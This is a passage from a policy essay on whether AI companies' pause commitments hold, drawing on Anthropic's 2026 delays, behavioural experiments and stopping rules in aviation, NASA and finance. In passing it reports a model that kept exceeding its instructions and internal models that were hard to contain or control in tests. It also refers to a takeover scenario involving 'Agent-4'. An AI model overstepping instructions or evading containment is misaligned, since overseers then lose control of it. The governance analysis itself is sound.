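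Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the delays would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate for the six-week pretraining delay was only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length, because research continues during the delay. He thinks that is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

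Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If Anthropic's next model comes out six weeks late, the company may lose a good part of its commercial lead, even though the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Most of the safety benefit would then come from training the model after the security work instead of before it.

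### Slowing down without the others

Anthropic went further than its earlier statements suggested it would. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators, and said that pacing did not mean halting training. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A month later, Anthropic had delayed a training run without a matching promise from its rivals.

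Anthropic adopted only a 14-day wait on its own, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of pause trigger, but it depends on what the people in charge believe, which a scenario writer would still have to guess.

The 14-day wait is closer to an ordinary rule. It applies to every new frontier model, regardless of what rivals do or whether anyone has noticed a problem. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, but METR and the other evaluators now working inside the company could check whether it waited. GovAI's researchers had suggested modest promises of this kind after the February rewrite. However, Anthropic can easily abandon the wait because it has called it an experiment.

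### The case that discretion worked

Supporters of flexibility can argue that these events bear out Karnofsky's doubt that anyone can specify good conditions for a pause in advance. The capability thresholds of 2023 would not have caught most of the problems that led to pauses in 2026, such as faulty training environments, tests with accidental internet access and a model that kept exceeding its instructions. Leaders who were free to respond to these problems stopped only the affected work.

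In August, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly described pacing as giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it had to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. A company that had promised a fixed pause might have stopped for too long or too short a time, depending on the size of the problem.

The pauses also show that companies in a competitive race can still delay some work voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work while preparing to go public, and the delay to pretraining came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. These events don't fit a scenario in which company leaders never stop anything that a rival hasn't stopped.

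### Why critics were unimpressed

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the most that the 14-day wait might gain. If the point of no return is six model generations away and nothing advances during each wait, the gain is 84 days (6 × 14). He had earlier compared Amodei's September proposal to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the figures, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop. Lifland's estimate is lower, at two to four weeks, because Lifland assumes that research with older models continues during each wait.

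Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. This puts him on the side of Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, against Scott Alexander, in a debate over whether companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. One reader replying to StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology and 60 percent when somebody else does.

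Whether the reader is right depends on how stopping would affect everyone else. Suppose that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, a figure I made up for illustration. Stopping alone would then be better only if it had more than a 57 percent chance of getting the others to stop too (0.20 ÷ 0.35). The disagreement seems to be largely about that chance, though Häggström would presumably reject the 80 percent as well.

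Other critics focused on who judges the pauses. After the summer, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked for "predictable, verifiable" pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In November, another of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was real until an evaluator with access to the training schedule reports on it.

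The delays came amid intense public pressure. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought in August that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. In November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Days earlier, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

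On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that restricting a model to internal use would not make it safe. If these employees are right, a release pause addresses only part of the danger, and the limits on internal use matter more.

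Pauses made under pressure still count as pauses. Employees and the public acted as the kind of audience Lohmann described, but they punished companies for appearing reckless and did not need a broken promise to do so. This suggests that forecasters should ask who would find out about a warning and what they could do to the company. In *AI 2027* the public learns about Agent-4 only through a leaked memo, whereas in 2026 the companies and the British government published accounts of the incidents within weeks.

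That kind of pressure may weaken when it is most needed. Another of StanislavKrym's readers did not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose people's trust for a very small gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, which is when a takeover scenario is set.

The November delays may also not have cost Anthropic much. Its shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, but they rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else, and Amodei describes the delays as costly. But leaders who expect a delay not to hurt the share price are in an easier position than a board that has to give up its company's lead. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right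 thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

### How far these cases can be trusted

The ten cases in the table are far from independent. OpenAI and Anthropic made all but one of the decisions, and several followed from events in the same few weeks in July. The halts of known length lasted between two and about six weeks. A writer can reasonably use these cases to justify a scenario in which a company stops part of its training for a month after an embarrassing incident, but they give little guidance on a year-long halt with a rival close behind.

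The list is also incomplete in a way that makes discretion look better. Companies tend to announce their pauses, though Anthropic revealed some of its summer pauses only at the end of August. If executives saw a warning and decided to continue, the public would usually not hear about it. Without knowing how often that happened, nobody can calculate how often leaders pause when they see a warning.

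In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning for a matter of weeks, although OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level and Anthropic's had no comparable rule. This suggests that the incidents influenced the decisions more than the written policies did, but the similarity could be a coincidence, because the incidents differed in severity and OpenAI also had a threshold to deal with at the time.

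It is even harder to say what a binding trigger would have done in Anthropic's case. Under the old policy, the November determination might have led to a pause of years, or the board might have rewritten the policy in a week and avoided any delay. Discretion can therefore look weak if the six-week delay is compared with the first outcome, or useful if it is compared with the second.

January should provide a somewhat better test. Anthropic has said publicly that it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, and by then a rival may have released a stronger model. If Anthropic extends the delay anyway, its leaders will have accepted a disadvantage they could not have been sure of in November. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators' account of the security work to tell whether the company met the standard or lost patience.

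## Experiments on advance plans and on the price of backing down

No one can observe what Anthropic would have done in the autumn of 2026 under a stricter policy. But in an experiment, researchers can give one group a rule or a promise, give another group neither, and then present both with the same decision. Psychologists have used this method to study whether deciding in advance changes what people do, and political scientists have used it to measure how much support a leader loses by breaking a promise.

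### Plans that people still want to carry out

Psychologists study a similar kind of if-then commitment, called an implementation intention. A person who already has a goal adds a plan of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". For example, someone who wants to exercise more might plan to go for a run when they get home from work every Monday. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe such a plan as handing control to the situation, because the person has linked a cue to a response and has less to decide when the cue appears. On the substitution view, a pause trigger does much the same for a company.

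Advance plans work fairly well. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, having a plan improved results by 0.65 standard deviations compared with having only the goal. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. By 2024 researchers could draw on 642 tests, with average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. At 0.27, the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one. Plans helped more when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and strongly wanted to reach the goal.

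That last condition limits what we can learn about boards from these experiments. A plan helps people who forget, get distracted or keep putting off the start. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model remembers its promise but breaks it because another choice looks better when the time comes. A well-rehearsed plan won't solve the same problem in a board that no longer wants to stop.

The results are more encouraging for small triggers that ordinary staff carry out, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts. The cue is clear, the staff can practice the response, and most of them presumably have less to lose from a short interruption than a chief executive has from giving up a training run.

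### Stopping rules for failing products

Experiments on escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing project despite bad news, come closer to the decision a board would face. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation. Setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it worked, and so did judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

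Some of this research has not held up well. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one failed attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work, under *Deescalation strategies*. That attempt tested the way of judging people, so the result on minimum targets has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The atlas's entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed and one failed replication of Staw's founding 1976 experiment, which tested whether people stick more firmly to a losing course that they chose themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) then found partial support for Staw's result.

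The most useful study for pause triggers, *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), compared rules that people set for themselves with rules set by someone else. Senior executives had to decide whether to keep selling a losing product, and the study tested five ways to make stopping easier. Better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to their own decision rule. A predetermined rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide worked slightly better still. Neither completely removed the bias toward continuing.

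*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that 34 percent of the executives in that study's control condition (14 of 41) kept the product, compared with 45 to 100 percent in the other conditions. All 20 academic experts who saw only the financial information dropped it.

Companies write frontier safety frameworks for themselves, and rules of that type barely helped. A threshold written into law, or a decision made by an agency, resembles the two methods that did help. This fits the calculation in the theory section, where a halt under pressure became likely only after outsiders had taken over most of the steps.

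A new decision-maker may not be enough, however. Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave 142 business students and mid-level managers a case about a company that makes valves. Some participants decided whether to invest $2.5 million in a new product, while others only gave an opinion and left the decision to a boss. Two years later in the case, the product had a low market share because of a production fault that nobody could correct, and selling the equipment would bring in more than the company could expect to earn by continuing. Of the 130 participants analyzed, 52 percent kept the product.

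Responsibility for the launch made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for participants' current beliefs about the product. People who started out optimistic read the bad news too favorably, whether or not they had made the original decision. An outsider therefore helps mainly by not sharing the insiders' optimism. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is new, but it includes company representatives, who may well share OpenBrain's hopes for Agent-4. In a test at a working organization, Dunegan and colleagues found only conditional support for the advice to change decision-makers.

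### Narrowly missing the target

A stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a version of the valve case in which the product's market share had fallen to 23.75 percent. Half the groups had a rule that the share must be at least 25 percent. 73 percent of participants with the rule continued with the product, compared with 51 percent of those without it.

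Liang attributes this to the rule giving people an easier target than the company's real goal. The product was failing to meet the real goal but had nearly met the rule. Participants who faced the rule did rate the performance as less bad and the objective as easier to reach. The effect was largest among people who had not launched the product themselves. Of these, 69 percent continued when they had the rule and 35 percent when they did not, so the rule removed most of the benefit of a fresh decision-maker.

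In a second study with 129 students, the minimum was 10 percent and the product reached 9.5 percent. Of the students given the rule, 60 percent continued, compared with 43 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Both studies took place in a classroom, where ignoring the rule had no consequences. Liang also tested only narrow misses, so the results don't contradict the finding that predetermined rules can help.

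Narrow misses matter for AI companies because many of their measurements fall close to the threshold. If a company's safeguards have to block 95 percent of attacks and they block 94, its leaders may think the safeguards team has almost succeeded and let work continue while the team finishes. The numerical triggers that are easiest for outsiders to check also make near misses most visible. A numerical rule will probably hold better when a model fails badly than when it nearly passes.

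### What a broken promise does to a leader's approval

Many experiments have studied Lohmann's audience costs, mostly in the context of presidents and wars. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used public opinion surveys to ask about an imaginary crisis in which a foreign country invades its neighbor. The president either says that the United States will stay out or threatens to send troops. The president sends none in either case, so any difference in approval comes from the threat and the failure to carry it out.

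The empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points. Tomz found that the loss grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. When he asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

But some people may dislike the threat itself. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued that the standard comparison mixes this with dislike of inconsistency, and so may overstate how much the public cares about leaders keeping their word. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, offer a way to separate the two by also testing a president who promises to stay out and then goes in. Their sample of 2,226 Americans, recruited online in the summer of 2014, was younger, more educated and more male than the population.

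| What the president announced | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cites new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not asked |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% | Not asked |
| Troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

A president who threatened to send troops but stayed out lost 22 points compared with one who stayed out without having made a threat. A president who promised to stay out but sent troops lost 12 points compared with one who had threatened to send them and did. Suppose a president loses i points for inconsistency and t points for making a threat, whatever happens next. A president who breaks a threat loses both, so i + t = 22. One who breaks a promise to stay out loses only i, but the president in the comparison loses t for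 having made a threat, so i − t = 12. Under these assumptions, a president loses 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for making a threat.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that people mind both kinds of inconsistency equally. Levy and colleagues suggest that they may not. Respondents were more inclined to assume that a president had learned something new if he went to war after promising to stay out than if he backed down from a threat. The threat also named the condition that would trigger it, so a breach was easy to recognize, while people may have heard the promise as "we will stay out for now".

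The evidence of a penalty for breaking a promise to stay out is also weaker. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment with respondents surveyed in July and August 2021. It again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for going in after promising to stay out. If that second penalty is really zero, then by the same calculation half the penalty for an empty threat would come from the threat itself.

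A developer that promises to pause and then carries on has broken a promise of restraint, the kind people seem to punish less. But a well-written pause trigger states its condition as plainly as the president's threat did. Levy and colleagues did not test a promise of restraint with an explicit condition, so it is unclear which feature would matter more.

### The cost of keeping the promise

An audience cost changes a decision only if backing down would hurt the leader more than doing what was promised. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had shown backing down was unpopular but had not compared this with how unpopular going to war would be. They therefore measured approval after every crisis outcome, including war.

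The figures from Levy and colleagues allow a similar comparison. A president who has made a threat gets 53 percent approval for carrying it out and 29 percent for backing down, a difference of 24 points. A president who has promised to stay out gets 51 percent for keeping the promise and 41 percent for breaking it, a difference of only 10 points. Losing 10 points of approval might well decide a close question, but it would probably not stop a president who thought the war was vital. A board that expects to lose a race for superintelligence may be just as hard to deter.

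### When the leader has new evidence

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who backs down from a threat can largely escape punishment by citing new information. In their experiment, 39 percent approved of a president who did this, and 33 percent approved of one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty. People's views of the president's competence explained much of their reaction.

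Levy and colleagues found an even stronger effect. With the new information, approval of a president who backed down from a threat rose from 29 to 65 percent, 12 points higher than approval of one who carried out the threat. Approval of a president who broke a promise to stay out rose from 41 to 51 percent, equal to approval of one who kept the promise.

This is a serious problem for pause promises, because an AI developer will nearly always have new evidence, whether from tests of its latest model or from each month's news about rivals. In the experiment, new information reduced the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint from 12 points to 2, which is indistinguishable from zero. If it reduced the loss from breaking the promise in the theory section's example by the same proportion, that loss would fall from 8 to about 1.3. This is less than the 5 the developer gains by continuing under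 ordinary pressure, so the promise would no longer hold it back.

Some of this forgiveness is healthy. A promise made in 2023 may turn out to rest on a mistake, and a public that punished every change of mind would encourage companies to stick to bad rules. But the surveys tell respondents that the president received the information and that military experts agreed with the new course, and nobody in the story calls it a pretext. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people can recognize a bad excuse.

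In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately. New intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and intelligence had a slightly larger effect. A company that wanted its pause promise to hold could therefore state in advance what evidence would release it from the promise and which outside experts would have to agree. It would lose some flexibility, but employees and journalists could more easily recognize an excuse that didn't meet those conditions.

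### Do audience costs decide real crises?

Historians and political scientists who have studied actual crises are skeptical. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them. Other case studies found no instance in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. People worried about their country's reputation and honor largely regardless of whether their leader had made an explicit threat.

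If this carries over to AI, a promise to pause would add less public pressure than its supporters hope. A public that wants AI development to slow down would be angry with a company that keeps developing it quickly, even if the company had never promised to stop, while a public that wants the new model would forgive a broken promise. The protests and open letters of 2026 fit this pattern, since most of them did not depend on a broken promise.

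One reply to the historians is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid making threats they might not carry out, so the largest audience costs seldom show up in the record. This was one reason researchers turned to experiments. AI companies can avoid audience costs in the same way, by making looser promises or by withdrawing a strict one before anything triggers it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

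### From survey respondents to a company board

Business students seem to be a reasonable substitute for managers in the product experiments. Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated the earlier study's control condition with 20 of their own participants, and 60 percent dropped the product, compared with 66 percent of the senior executives in the earlier study. With so few people, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. A bigger assumption is that results from a half-hour exercise apply to a meeting where the directors' own shares and reputations are at stake.

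Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, whereas a board decides as a group. Colleagues may not correct each other's optimism. Liang cites research in which groups also persisted with failing projects, even when each member had little personal responsibility for them.

The surveys are harder to apply to AI companies. They measure the opinions of people who have nothing at stake and no power over the president beyond an eventual vote. A company answers to employees, investors, customers and regulators, who may want opposite things. A 12-point drop in public approval might barely affect a developer, while losing 12 percent of its safety researchers could cripple its work. Investors might even reward the company for breaking its promise. Modelers should therefore not use a percentage from these experiments as the penalty for reneging. The more useful finding is that the penalty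 depends heavily on whether the company has a believable explanation.

Researchers and employees can judge such an explanation better than the public can, but they need time and access to the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out almost four months after the date it covered, while the crisis over Agent-4 lasts only weeks. A company in OpenBrain's position could cite new evidence, break its promise and keep going for months before outsiders established whether the evidence was sound.

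## What happened to pre-set stopping rules in other fields

Airlines, space agencies, legislatures, stock exchanges and bank supervisors have written rules about when to stop, and people have had to apply them with lives, careers or a lot of money at stake. The rules for landing an airliner are the best documented, because the condition for stopping arises many times a day and flight recorders capture what pilots do next.

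### Unstable approaches

A landing approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed, and descending at a normal rate, with its wheels down and flaps set. Airlines require the approach to be stable by a chosen height, typically 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it is unstable at that height or becomes unstable below it, the pilots must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Most airlines require this if even one criterion is breached.

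The rule that pilots should go around when an approach is unstable is well designed for an if-then commitment. Its limits are mostly numerical, pilots train for the maneuver, and going around usually uses some extra fuel and takes perhaps 15 minutes. Yet Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that pilots mostly ignore the rule, in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. About 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews land anyway in 95 to 97 percent of those.

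The well-known 97 percent figure rested in 2017 on a handful of earlier analyses and off-the-record accounts from organizations that had tracked compliance. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US officials, airlines and manufacturers, published better evidence in its *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022). The report combined flight data from 2015 to 2018 with pilots' reports, controllers' reports and weather records. It also found that crews went around after only 3 percent of unstable approaches, rising to 16 percent when the approach was egregiously unstable. Crews were therefore more likely to go around after a larger breach, as the experiments on near misses suggested, but most still landed.

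Compliance with the airlines' own rules may be even lower. Blajev and Curtis note that the US definition for flight data requires more than two breaches, so the figures leave out many approaches on which an airline's rule already called for a go-around.

People have to choose the limits a computer uses to detect an unstable landing approach. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) describes how a European program tested its definition on about 1.4 million flights. Counting brief descents at 1,000 feet per minute produced too many false alarms, so the designers set the first limit at 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds. They required three breaches above 500 feet but only one below. The designers made these judgments without the pressure of landing an aircraft.

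### Why the pilots continued

Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots. Some had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned them to recall one event or the other. Those who recalled landing rated the approach 2.4 out of 6 for how risky and unmanageable it had been, while those who recalled going around rated it 4.2.

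Commercial pressure seems to have mattered much less. On a four-point scale of influence, pilots who landed rated it 1.6 and those who went around rated it 1.4. Both groups rated direct company pressure at about 1.3. Most pilots who continued apparently thought they could handle the approach, and many considered their company's criteria unrealistic. But the pilots were reporting from memory, and an approach that ended safely may seem less risky afterwards.

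The pilots who landed also tended to agree that they should not have, rating their agreement at 4.2 out of 6. Only 45 percent said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Hardly any said it reprimanded them for going around, so the problem was weak enforcement of the rule rather than punishment for obeying it.

Of 880 visits to a separate survey for managers, only 164 led to a completed questionnaire, which Blajev and Curtis took as an early sign of disengagement. Colleagues in the cockpit had more effect on whether pilots went around. Among pilots who did, 56 percent remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed.

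Pilots have some reason to continue an unstable approach, because many such approaches are not very dangerous and going around has its own risks. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed changing the criteria so that pilots would find them more sensible, and letting crews agree on certain exceptions before the descent. An AI company could make the same argument for revising a threshold that models keep crossing without harm.

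Pilots are badly placed to learn from experience how dangerous it is to land from an unstable approach. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warned in August that more crews were doing so. It put the chance of a later adverse event, usually a hard landing, a deep landing or a tail strike, at 80 to 100 times the normal level. Suppose that a stable approach leads to such an event once in 50,000 landings, an invented figure. At 90 times that risk, a continued unstable approach leads to one about once in 560 landings. A pilot who makes 400 landings a year, 16 of them from unstable approaches, would then wait about 35 years on average for the first one. Nearly all of that pilot's unstable approaches would end without such an event, which could make the rule against continuing them seem too strict.

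The British regulator leaves the final decision to the captain but tries to limit the acceptable reasons for continuing to land. The captain should be able to point to a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around the greater risk on that occasion. Busy airspace is not normally enough, and pressure to keep to the schedule never is. This is much narrower than the escape clauses in AI policies, most of which depend on what competitors do. An AI developer could reply that a reckless rival is a real hazard, but the developer also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

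A couple of airlines told the Flight Safety Foundation that their crews went around nearly every time. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found wide differences between airlines, but could not tell whether training, culture or something else explained them. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic cockpit alerts might be the most effective single remedy. They also wanted managers to set compliance targets and follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Progress has been slow, and AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gave a go-around rate of 3 to 5 percent and called the problem decades old.

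### The launch constraint on the Space Shuttle

NASA had a stopping rule for the part whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's two booster rockets, and each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, when rings came back from flights burned, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

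In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April shuttle flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, when the analysis had predicted at most 0.090, and the second O-ring had begun to erode too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, responded in July with a launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, the constraint held up launches until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight.

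Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, six times before *Challenger*'s last mission and once for the mission itself, so it never stopped a launch. He had imposed the constraint himself, and he also judged whether the evidence met it and had the authority to waive it.

Mulloy also understood the launch constraint differently from others. He thought it meant that the project had to present its data at the review before each flight and show that any damage was within past experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought it meant that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. By his own reading, Mulloy was following the rule each time he let a Shuttle fly. The definition allowed this because the project could argue that the next flight would be safe instead of making a repair.

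The margins behind those arguments were thin. At earlier reviews, NASA had accepted a possible loss of 0.090 inches of ring because a ring had sealed in a test after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5 percent. Mulloy gave the commission a wider margin, saying that a joint could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, more than twice the worst erosion found in the joints between the rocket's segments.

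NASA required managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, but this one did not reach it. The Presidential Commission found that three senior officials involved in the final review, including the head of the Shuttle program, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December 1985, NASA engineers asked Thiokol to clear long-standing problems from the records, and Thiokol proposed closing this one although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but on January 23, 1986, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed. *Challenger* broke up five days later, killing all seven people on board.

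The constraint was also on the wrong joint. NASA had formally attached it to the problem in the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was between segments of the rocket. Enforcing the constraint would still have kept *Challenger* on the ground, but the launch could have gone ahead if managers had solved only the nozzle problem.

Joint temperature would have been a better trigger. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had O-ring damage, while all four flights at 63°F or colder did. The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the damaged flights and saw no pattern. Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. After NASA managers challenged the engineers, Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation the same evening, which shows how easy it is to overrule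 a numerical limit that engineers first propose during a crisis.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. People gradually come to treat something abnormal as normal because it keeps happening without a disaster. Vaughan saw it again in the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after foam had repeatedly struck the spacecraft. Blajev and Curtis use the same idea to explain unstable landings.

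The same managers did obey another limit that week, calling off the January 27 launch because of strong crosswinds. The wind was easy to measure, the delay was one day, and nobody had to admit to a design fault. Obeying the O-ring constraint would have meant an open-ended delay while engineers redesigned a joint. The redesign took more than two and a half years after the accident.

### Deficit targets in Washington and Brussels

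In 1985 the US Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains that the act did not itself reduce the deficit but set a limit on it that fell each year. If Congress exceeded the limit, the president had to cancel spending across many programs through an order called a sequester. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, the act's designers wanted the threat of automatic cuts to force Congress to deal with the deficit, with the cuts taking effect only if that failed. Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would work in much the same way.

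The Gramm-Rudman Act originally relied on the Comptroller General, an official outside the president's administration, to determine the size of the cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress could remove that official. The next year, Congress gave the job to the president's budget office. It also relaxed the targets and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, as the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* records.

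The automatic cuts did begin on three occasions. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters* gives the original savings and what later happened to them:

| Fiscal year | Savings ordered | Savings left after later laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | None, after a budget agreement replaced them |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | $4.55 billion |

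Only about a third of the $47.8 billion in cuts survived, and the deficit in those three years averaged about $60 billion above the target. The budget agreement that replaced the 1988 cuts might count as a partial success, since the threat of a sequester was meant to produce agreements. But a target also works badly if it depends on things Congress doesn't control. A recession increases the deficit, and automatic spending cuts can then make the recession worse.

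The trigger also depended on a forecast. The budget office compared the target with the deficit it expected near the start of the fiscal year, so an optimistic forecast could prevent a sequester. Nobody had to make up the difference later. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends partly on the company's forecasts, though in 2026 the forecast led the company to declare the threshold met.

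In 1990 Congress changed what the rule measured. The Congressional Research Service reports that from 1991 to 2002, sequesters enforced limits on annual spending and a requirement that new laws pay for themselves. Legislators could be held to these because they concerned Congress's own actions. The new rules lasted longer, and the budget was in surplus by 1998, although a strong economy helped. Once there was a surplus, Congress used the emergency exception to get around the limits, and even classified the cost of the 2000 census as an emergency, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

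The European Union let member governments decide whether to enforce the deficit limit that bound them. They are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income. When France and Germany broke the limit, the European Commission recommended the next step towards penalties, but in November 2003 the governments' finance ministers voted to put the procedure on hold. In 2005 they rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions. No government paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the first 25 years. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, has calculated that governments complied with the EU's fiscal rules only a little more than half of the time. Ministers who vote to punish another country may later face the same vote, so outside judges are of limited use if they expect to need leniency themselves.

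### Stock exchanges and banks

Stock exchanges have rules that stop trading without anyone having to decide. In the United States, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall halts it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent halt happened four times in eight trading days, and each time trading stopped and resumed as the rules required.

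China's version of the trading halt lasted four days. From January 4, 2016, a 5 percent fall in a leading index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On January 7 it closed less than half an hour after it opened, and that night the regulator suspended the system. The halts had worked as written, but they seem to have made the panic worse. With only two percentage points between the limits, investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second.

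Of the examples here, this one best supports flexibility, because keeping a badly designed rule would probably have done more harm than dropping it. China's regulator learned from two bad days that the rule was badly designed, and could withdraw it overnight. If an AI pause trigger is first tested during a real crisis, the people in charge may not be able to tell a badly designed rule from a good one that is painful to follow.

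In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. A 1991 law therefore reduced supervisors' discretion by requiring them to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls below a series of limits. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, supervisors must generally close it or take control within 90 days, although they can grant extensions.

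Supervisors did close banks under this law, but often too late. More than 400 US banks failed between 2008 and 2011, and most of the failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, which the law was supposed to prevent. The duty to act was strict, but its trigger was a bank's capital, which falls only when the bank recognizes its losses, and a troubled bank has good reason to delay that. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because the rules let it leave large losses on its bonds out of the calculation, so the duty to act did not apply.

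### What made rules hold

The table includes the crosswind limit as a rule that held under the same managers who waived the O-ring constraint.

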